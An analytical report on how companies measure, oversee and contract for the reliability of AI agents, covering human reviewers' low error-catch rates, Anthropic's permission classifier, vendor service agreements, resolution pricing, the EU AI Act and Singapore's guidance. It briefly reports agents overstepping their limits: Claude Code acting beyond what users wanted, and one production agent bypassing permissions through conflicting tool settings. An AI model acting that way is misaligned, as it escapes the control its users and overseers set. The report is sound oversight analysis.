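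These testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. A finance employee who approves real refunds may do better. But wrong refunds may also be harder to spot, because most look ordinary, while the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The blogger Simon Willison accepts that the fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still lets 11% through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't regard the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

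People can supervise an agent by stepping in when they see a problem, instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had switched from checking every action to watching for trouble.

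The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But these figures don't show whether the agent asked, or users interrupted, at the right moments. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. Others had nothing to do with errors, such as when the user wanted to do the next step herself.

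### How often reviewers find errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functionality. They still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. At that rate, about 300 of the shop's 500 errors would reach customers.

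Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Other studies also report low rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person supervised a team of agents. For comparison, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which scientists reviewed manuscripts containing deliberate errors.

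| Reviewers | What they checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of three X-ray experiments | Work by specialised agents | 12%, 12% and 26% |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | Commands from a coding agent | 14% |
| Peer reviewers | Scientific manuscripts | 25% to 33% |
| Programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Short functions that passed the checks | 39% |
| Teaching experts (*EduPanel*) | AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% |

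The X-ray figures may understate what the supervisor could have found, because other agents could correct an error first. The peer reviewers' results suggest that people are poor at finding errors in plausible work, whoever produced it.

Larger errors are also easier to catch. The teaching experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. If the shop plants 5,000-euro refunds for kettles, it will learn little about how often reviewers approve a 50-euro refund for a 30-euro toaster. The shop should plant copies of mistakes the agent has made, and the harness must cancel any that a reviewer approves.

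Suppose the shop plants 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 40. The 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 67% to 89%, so about 234 to 299 errors would reach customers in the opening example. The shop would miss its objective even at the low end of that range, so a test this small would be enough to show that it was falling short.

### What makes reviewers miss more

Correcting an error is usually more work than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age, and sceptics caught more errors. The shop would create the same problem if approving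 a refund took one click and rejecting it required a written explanation.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. If an agent improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of those that remain.

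In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times (7%) and a wrong judgement for correct advice 29 times. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often as without it, but their estimates were less accurate.

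Better explanations can increase confidence without improving judgement much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display that listed a task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. They found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds instead of 271), but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. The new display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent counted as met, even if the agent was wrong.

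*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers who had an AI assistant with citations were more accurate than those without one, and 24% to 34% faster on most of the legal requirements. Citations may work better in these cases because each requirement has a document that can settle it. A refund reviewer could have the same advantage if the screen showed the order line and the policy clause instead of the agent's account of its reasoning.

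Laboratory studies may also exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relied too heavily on AI advice and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no over-reliance used experts on tasks from their own field.

### A doubling of output at a software company

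Experts doing their own jobs can still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had ordered that output be doubled with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026, ten months after the order, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21.

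The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about 50%, while automated review grew from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before, though a silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in open-source AI projects as signs of automation increased.

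But the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a reversal happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The measure therefore misses undiscovered defects and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The share also depends on total output. He et al. estimate that reversals per developer increased 1.4 times while all pull requests increased 1.8 times, so the share fell even though there were more reversals.

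Bug fixes per developer increased 2.6 times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, which is weak evidence that the new code was not unusually faulty. The shop would face the same uncertainty if it judged its reviewers by how many payments it later had to reverse.

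### Human callers behind Meta's agent

A person can take over an agent's task instead of checking its work. In *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, carried by The Business Times, Reuters reported in September 2026 that Meta had tested this for Muse, which can telephone businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Some businesses wouldn't talk to Muse, and one employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. According to the report, Meta turned on a feature for half of its employees that let Muse pass calls to human contractors.

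A Meta vice-president wrote that some tests suggested people could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI. Meta might therefore have missed a 98% objective even with people making the calls.

Employees objected that contractors could receive sensitive information by mistake, which would undermine Meta's promise to keep each user's session separate and secure. One employee, reading the transcript of a call about his internet bill, found a racist reference by a contractor. The vice-president conceded that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement before testing it, and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesman said employees' response was overwhelmingly positive and the test was meant to find such problems before a public release.

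Earlier agents also had hidden human help. Shivam recalls in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that in 2019 a person started about a quarter of the calls made by Google's booking service Duplex, and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed a person. People were therefore involved in about 36% of calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). A customer who saw only the share of successful bookings would have overestimated what the AI could do. A company that promises a success rate should report separately how many tasks people finished, and let customers know who may see their data.

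### Remedies

Reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases can catch more errors. In the earlier example, escalating everything below 94% confidence gives reviewers 1,200 requests, of which 259 (22%) are errors. Raising the threshold to 98% gives them 4,000 requests, of which 343 (9%) are errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in the shorter queue but 49% in the longer one, the rate at which Epping and colleagues' students caught cancerous cells when 10% of cells were cancerous. Reviewers would then correct 207 errors in the shorter queue and 168 in the longer one, despite doing more than three times as many reviews. Results from students sorting cells are only a rough guide to how well employees check refunds, so the shop should measure both catch rates with planted errors before it extends the queue.

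Users of Claude Code also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because a plan leaves more room for disagreement.

Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. On a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the true share of cancerous cells at 20% but varied the share among the practice images that gave feedback. People who saw 50% cancerous cells in practice missed fewer cancerous cells than people who saw 20%, but their errors shifted towards false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done,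 though practice could explain some of that improvement. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may be more alert than usual, and the test would then overstate how well they normally catch errors.

A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. With the teaching experts' rates (44% of errors caught, 10% false alarms), two independent reviewers would catch

1 − (1 − 0.44)² = 69%

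of errors if either could stop a payment, but they would also stop 19% of correct ones. Majority voting would make matters worse, because three such reviewers would outvote an error only 41% of the time. More votes help only when each reviewer is right more than half the time.

It is also hard to find reviewers who don't make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. In Anthropic's test, people rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding human review would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who looks at different evidence has a better chance of catching errors that others miss. In the X-ray experiments, agents often found faults through code and logs, while the human supervisor noticed that the measurements had drifted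 towards one type of structure in the sample. The shop could have one reviewer read the policy while another checks the customer's photograph against the order.

Rotating reviewers has only indirect support. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits this, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Rotation could at best restore the early rate, which was already low. Alertness can also fade within minutes, which a new shift every two hours would not prevent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

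Delays and reversible actions reduce the harm from errors that reviewers miss. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted almost as readily where a mistake would spread as where it wouldn't, so a company can't rely on the agent to hold back. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files within a project without a classifier check, because developers can inspect and undo those edits. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so a company could concentrate its checks on a small share of an agent's work.

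The refund agent lacks this advantage because most of its cases end in a payment. But while it holds a payment for a day, the shop can message the customer, for example, "We will refund 30 euros for your toaster tomorrow." A customer who returned a kettle will see the error at once, though a reviewer may not. Customers rarely report overpayments, so employees should spend their limited time looking for those.

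## What do organisations measure and promise today?

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents how they check them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Of the survey responses, the main results use only the 86 about agents in production or in a pilot.

### How companies check their agents

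| Practice | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The agent takes fewer than five | 47% | The same 60 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A model judge checks them | 52% | The same 31 |
| Rules check them | 42% | The same 31 |
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

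Every survey question was optional, so some of these shares come from far fewer than 86 answers. The 74% is 23 of 31 respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 86%. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could tick several methods, so their answers show only that they use it. Of the roughly 16 respondents who used a model judge, about 12 also had people checking.

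Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from material such as logs and support tickets. Building a set can take months in a regulated field with no public data. Teams whose agents write code can check outputs more easily, because they can compile the code and run tests. The insurance team learns of some errors only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.

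Two teams combine model judges and people as the earlier sections recommend for refunds. One automates insurance claims and the other helps a company's cloud engineers and business staff. Both use a model judge to give each response a confidence score. Experts check the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

Pan and colleagues don't say how large the samples are, and small samples can miss errors. Suppose the refund agent's judge is confident about 9,000 requests a month and 1% of those are wrong. A 2% sample would contain 180 requests and, on average, fewer than two of the 90 errors. In about one month in six, the sample would contain no errors (0.99^180 = 0.16), and a manager might conclude that all the confident decisions were correct.

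Most of the teams also limit the damage a mistake can do. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a sequence of steps that people set in advance. Six can only read data. One of these investigates outages and writes a report, and engineers decide what to change. Three work in a test copy of the system. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but has found that the agent can bypass them when tools and documents have conflicting settings. Of 67 survey respondents, 52% said their agents mainly serve their company's employees, who can overrule a bad answer more easily than a customer can.

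Much of this work also leaves time to wait for a person. Two-thirds of 53 respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and several interviewed teams said their agents were still about ten times faster than people. Voice agents are the main exception, because callers won't wait.

The interview guide included a question about service level requirements, but of the paper's 13 numbered findings, one concerns acceptable delay and none concerns a required success rate. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance, which includes reliability, first. Many teams seem to worry about reliability, but few seem to have defined it numerically.

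The sample leans towards people the researchers could reach. They started the interviews with contacts at large technology companies, and advertised the survey at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and on their professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study covers only agents that reached users. Abandoned projects may have used the same methods, so the study can't show that short runs and human checks made these agents succeed. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the shares as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

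The figures are also a year old, and the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Anthropic has since replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date, at least for coding.

### What providers put in their service agreements

The large model providers' service level agreements mostly cover whether the model responds at all, rather than whether its answers are correct.

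OpenAI sells Scale Tier to large customers, who reserve capacity on one specific version of a model for at least 30 days. OpenAI promises them 99.9% uptime and advertises "predictable latency", meaning faster and steadier responses than its ordinary service. For customers in general, OpenAI's *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says the company "will be publishing SLAs" and invites anyone with specific needs to get in touch. Customers can also use Fast mode for individual requests at a higher price per token.

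Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises software buyers, Microsoft promises 99.9% availability and credits customers 10% or 25% of the monthly charge when it falls short. Customers can get a credit for slow responses only if they have reserved capacity, and no customer gets one for a decline in the quality of the model's answers.

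The table sets these beside the offers of two companies that sell customer-service agents, Intercom and Zendesk.

| Offer | Availability | Speed | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Scale Tier | 99.9% uptime | "Predictable latency" | Not among the listed benefits |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | 99.9%, or a credit of 10% or 25% | A latency target, for reserved capacity only | Not covered |
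| Intercom's guarantee for large customers | Outside the guarantee | Outside the guarantee | At least 65% of conversations resolved, or a payment of $1 million |
| Zendesk's price per resolution | Doesn't affect the price | Doesn't affect the price | No charge unless Zendesk's model verifies the resolution |

An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 euros a month for its model under terms like Microsoft's. If the model is down for a whole day, about 330 customers get no answer and the shop receives at most 250 euros, enough to cover ten failures at 25 euros each. The shop receives nothing if the model stays up but gets 330 requests wrong.

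Model providers have a fair reason not to promise results. A provider doesn't write the shop's refund policy, choose its tools or see its order database, and any of these can cause a wrong refund. The company that supplies the whole agent is better placed to promise results, though it still depends on the shop's policy text and data.

The shop can partly protect itself by controlling when the model changes. To guard against declining quality, Redress Compliance recommends fixing the deployment to one version of the model and testing any new version before switching. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs old models alongside new ones, because an upgrade can break an agent built around the old model's behaviour. Fixing the version also keeps the shop's test results valid for longer. The shop can't keep the same version for ever, because providers retire models, and Microsoft's agreement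 doesn't cover that either. The consultancy suggests negotiating a notice period.

### When does a case count as resolved?

Some suppliers of customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. This pricing resembles a promise about quality because the supplier earns nothing from a failure, but the strength of that promise depends on the definition of "resolved".

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher), Intercom's help page on pricing, defines a resolution: "No further help is requested after the last AI answer." A customer can confirm the resolution by writing something like "OK thanks". If she leaves without asking for more help, Intercom assumes Fin has resolved her case.

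A customer who gives up therefore counts. The help page deals with this directly: if someone is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves, the business pays for an "Assumed Resolution", unless Fin noticed the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. Applied to the refund agent, the rules would work roughly like this:

| What happens | Does the shop pay? | Did the customer get the right result? |
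|---|---|---|
| The agent correctly explains why it can't give a refund, and she writes "OK thanks" | Yes | Yes |
| It refunds the toaster instead of the kettle, and she doesn't reply | Yes | No |
| It wrongly refuses a refund, and she gives up | Yes | No |
| She gives up, but returns to the same conversation a month later for more help | No, Intercom cancels the charge | Not yet |
| It asks whether she means the headphones or the kettle, and she never answers | No | Not yet |
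| She asks for a person | Usually not | That depends on the person |

The charge for a customer who gives up is cancelled only if she returns to the same conversation. The charge presumably stands if she phones the shop or complains to her bank.

There is an exception to "Usually not" in the last row. A business can have Fin collect details from a customer before a person takes over. If the customer has asked for a person and then stops answering Fin's questions, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Elsewhere on the same page, Intercom promises never to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person. A buyer should have the contract specify which rule applies.

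Some handoffs to people also cost $0.99. A procedure is a set of steps that Fin follows for one type of request. If the shop writes "send claims above 400 euros to the finance team" into a procedure, the handoff counts as a successful outcome and the shop pays. The handoff is free if the same sentence is in the shop's general escalation rules instead, although the customer's experience is the same. A shop that used paid outcomes to measure its agent's coverage would therefore include cases that its own staff finished.

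The pricing can also reward a supplier when its agent guesses instead of asking for clarification. If a customer writes "refund my last order" and the agent guesses which order she means, the supplier earns $0.99 as long as she doesn't object. If the agent asks and she doesn't answer, the supplier earns nothing. This doesn't show that Intercom has trained Fin to guess, and a supplier whose agent guessed badly would lose customers. But the shop should check how often the agent asks, because the price gives the supplier no reason to check.

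Even a perfect definition would leave most of the risk with the shop. A supplier that isn't paid for a failed case loses 99 cents, while the failure costs the shop 25 euros on average.

### Zendesk's two kinds of resolution

A vendor can also change its definition of a resolution during a contract. Zendesk, one of Intercom's competitors, complains that definitions vary "wildly" across the market, and it changed its own in May 2026. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (Zendesk, 2026) defines a contained resolution as a meaningful request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A verified resolution also needs "additional signals confirming the outcome was complete and satisfactory". Zendesk uses a language model to verify resolutions.

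Customers pay only for verified resolutions, before and after the change. But the headline figure, the automated resolution rate, now includes both kinds:

old rate = verified / all conversations

new rate = (contained + verified) / all conversations

Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations in a month. The agent does nothing useful in 1,000 of them and passes 3,500 to people. Another 1,500 end as contained resolutions and 4,000 as verified ones. The old rate counts only verified resolutions and is 40%, while the new one counts both kinds and is 55%, although the agent has done the same work. Zendesk warned its customers that they might see an increase, and it recalculated up to two years of past data so that the charts would not show a sudden jump. If a manager had promised the board a rate of 50%, the recalculated charts would show that the agent had already met it in earlier months.

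A customer who gives up after a wrong refusal could easily count as a contained resolution, since no person was involved and she didn't follow up. That alone would raise the headline rate without adding to the bill. Whether the shop was also charged for the conversation would depend on the model judge. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, an older page, describes the test for one type of agent. After 72 hours without activity, the last interaction had to be of an approved kind, such as positive feedback from the customer, and the judge had to confirm that the agent's response was relevant, which doesn't guarantee that it was correct.

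Separating the two kinds is better than assuming that silence means success, and Zendesk deserves credit for not charging for the doubtful kind. But Zendesk still uses its own model to determine what the buyer owes, and model judges tend to pass failures that an agent describes confidently. The shop could have its experts review a random sample of the verified resolutions each month, without seeing the verdicts, and compare the results with the bill. It should also copy the formula into the contract, so that a change to the dashboard can't alter what the supplier has promised.

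### Intercom's million-dollar guarantee

Intercom also offers a large payment if its product performs below a stated level, which few software suppliers do. Under *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, a business that joins a special programme receives $1 million if Fin's resolution rate doesn't reach 65%. The programme is open to businesses in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month, so the refund shop, with 10,000 requests, is far too small to join.

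A customer charged the list price of $0.99 for 65% of 250,000 conversations would pay about $161,000 a month. The payment is therefore worth roughly six months of fees, far more than a credit of 10% of one month's charge.

The 65% threshold is less demanding than the sum suggests. Intercom puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%, 11 points higher, but results vary between businesses. Lightspeed, a customer quoted on the same page, reports that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of its conversations, which would only just be enough. Intercom justifies the threshold in *What is the Fin Guarantee?* by saying that its own studies found human staff resolving the same share.

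A guaranteed resolution rate of 65% is closer to a coverage target than to the shop's promise of 98%. An agent that finished 70% of conversations and got a tenth of those wrong would meet the guarantee as long as few of the affected customers wrote back. Raising the guaranteed rate wouldn't fix this, because an agent could reach a higher rate more easily by never escalating.

Intercom also guarantees a refund to new customers who aren't fully satisfied in their first 90 days. It returns up to $1 million of their spending on Fin if they have used it in at least 250 paid conversations. They don't have to prove anything about the agent's performance. This may be more useful to a small shop than a promised rate, because the shop can review a few hundred refunds that Fin handled and leave if it dislikes what it finds. The guarantee doesn't cover errors that a new model or policy might bring after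 the third month.

### What a promise about correctness would involve

Nothing prevents a supplier from promising correct results, and the contract language that Jouneaux and Cabot designed has a place for accuracy. The difficulty is agreeing when the supplier has broken the promise. Suppose that the contract requires 98% accuracy, that an outside firm reviews 400 random requests each month, and that the supplier pays a penalty if the firm finds 14 or more failures. By chance, the supplier's chance of paying in a given month would be:

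| True accuracy | Average failures in the sample | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 | About 3% |
| 97% | 12 | About 32% |
| 95% | 20 | About 94% |

A good supplier would rarely be penalised because of an unlucky sample, and an agent that made two and a half times as many errors as allowed would almost always be caught. But an agent at 97%, which makes 100 more errors a month than the shop's budget permits, would escape the penalty in two months out of three. A lower limit would catch it more often but also penalise good suppliers more often. Larger samples would help both sides but take longer to review, and at ten minutes each, 400 reviews already take 67 hours.

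The penalty should also reflect the harm. If the shop loses 25 euros per failure, 100 extra failures cost it 2,500 euros, so a penalty of 100 euros would change little. The supplier will reasonably want to exclude failures that the shop caused, such as by carelessly editing the policy text. Someone then has to establish the cause of each failure, which takes longer than counting failures.

### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

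The European Union's AI Act sets rules on some of these questions for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring or credit scoring and AI built into certain regulated products, but probably not a refund agent.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare its accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must guard against biased outputs influencing what it learns next.

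The article sets no number. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the system, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A company that buys a hiring agent will therefore find a declared accuracy in the manual, which is more than most buyers of agents get today. But two suppliers could declare different metrics, such as the share of candidates ranked correctly and the share of CVs read correctly, and the buyer couldn't compare them.

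Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
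- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

The article contains only one number. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

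The article doesn't set the share of errors that overseers must catch. This is a considerable gap, because staff could have a stop button, training on over-reliance and the authority to override the system, and still approve most of the wrong outputs they see, as reviewers did in several of the studies of human checking. A planted-error test would show whether the oversight works, but the article doesn't require one.

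These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The central requirement, an "appropriate level of accuracy", is unchanged in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which shows the new dates.

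### Approval points in Singapore's guidance

Singapore's guidance is more specific about when an agent should stop for a person. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, recommends that organisations require human approval at four kinds of point:

| Kind of action | IMDA's example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, or a final decision in medicine or law | Changing a customer's bank details |
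| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently, sending a message, making a payment | Paying a refund |
| Unusual | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | A refund to someone who has claimed five times this month |
| Set by the user | Purchases above an amount that the user chose | The shop's own limit of 400 euros |

Read literally, the second row requires a person to approve every refund. If 8,000 of the shop's 10,000 requests end in a payment and each approval takes two minutes, reviewers would spend 267 hours a month on approvals and would soon tire. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Elsewhere it describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. The shop could combine such a limit with a day's delay on smaller payments.

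One of the framework's case studies describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, applies different approval rules to different actions. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, for instance because it includes an added instruction to write a file, CodeBuddy asks again. This system reduces the number of prompts, but it depends on software recognising the riskier command.

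Another case study concerns payroll, which is closer to refunds. Before each month's run, the personnel director at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 issues a digital credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The refund shop could cap total refunds per day in the same way. Unlike a limit on single payments, a daily cap would stop an agent that misread a policy edit and paid hundreds of small refunds in an afternoon.

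IMDA also advises organisations to check that human oversight keeps working by tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, though an organisation would need to plant errors to confirm this. For high-risk actions, the framework suggests that people write a justification before approving or rejecting, so that approving is no easier than rejecting. If no approver can be reached, the action should be refused by default.

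Under the guidance, organisations buying an agent should consider performance guarantees, and should reconsider the deployment if gaps in the contract create more risk than they can tolerate. The guidance doesn't include a suggested level for those guarantees. If the refund shop's supplier promised only uptime, the contract would have such a gap, and the shop would have to decide whether its own checks, spending limits and delays were enough to fill it.

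## Why are thresholds hard to set for open-ended work?

Most refund requests have a right answer. Two employees who read the same order, message and policy will usually reach the same amount, and the shop can count how often the agent does too. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a report on whether to start selling coffee machines in Poland. If a supplier promised that 98% of such reports would be good, it would have to agree with the shop on who decides what is good and what counts as one failure.

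### Experts disagree about good work

Several different reports could serve the shop equally well, and two consultants might rank them in opposite orders. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this kind of disagreement on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5 using a rubric, discussed their differences in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement on which proposal was better was 53%. It rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence.

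Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which more time might have prevented. A reader of *TASTE* calculated on the forum LessWrong that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores were at least two points apart and the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree only 77% of the time, even on these clearer cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

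Agreement of 77% limits what threshold anyone could set. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each expert finds it with probability a, and that experts err independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

At 77% agreement, each expert's accuracy, a, is about 87%. An agent with perfect judgement would therefore match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time and miss a 98% target because of the expert's errors. Taking the majority view of three experts would raise the figure to about 95%, still below the target.

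A better target is for the agent to agree with an expert as often as a second expert does. This doesn't help if the experts disagree because they want different things, such as a cautious report or a bold one. The shop's manager then has to decide what the shop wants before anyone starts grading.

A high agreement rate can be misleading too. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), people judged AI agents' attempts at paid freelance projects. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the work was acceptable. But nearly all of it was unacceptable, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. When graders compared two AI attempts and chose the better one or called a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. They made opposite choices in only 5.9% of comparisons, so most disagreements were over whether a difference was big enough to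 matter.

### One report or two hundred claims

The Polish report might contain 200 factual claims. If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, reports average two errors and only 13% have none (0.99^200). The supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though 87% of the shop's reports contain errors. For 98% of reports to be error-free, the agent could get only about one claim in 9,900 wrong.

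When accuracy is measured by counting claims, an agent can also raise its score by padding. A report with four errors in 200 claims is 98% accurate. If the agent adds 200 correct but trivial claims, such as the population of Warsaw, accuracy rises to 99% even though the padding makes the report worse.

Partial success is also hard to score. Suppose a customer returns three items that cost 20, 30 and 250 euros, and the agent refunds only the two cheaper ones. It has refunded two-thirds of the items but only 17% of the money, and the customer will probably say it has failed. Mazeika and colleagues describe a freelance project that called for an eight-minute video. The agent delivered eight seconds, 1.7% of the required length, which was worth nothing to the client.

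The choice of scoring method greatly changes the results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks agents on 122 long professional tasks, using both a pass rate and a partial-credit score.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Opus 5.5 passed only one more task than GPT-6 Astra and earned less partial credit. The gap between passes and partial credit matters more. Assuming a passed task scores 100%, the tasks that Gemini 4 Carbon failed scored 58% on average. A buyer who can easily finish the remaining work might find such an agent very useful, but one who needs finished work would have to reject more than half of what it delivers.

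The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA reduces the main score for a whole piece of work to zero if it contains one material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Such a strict rule suits a court filing, where one false citation can discredit the rest.

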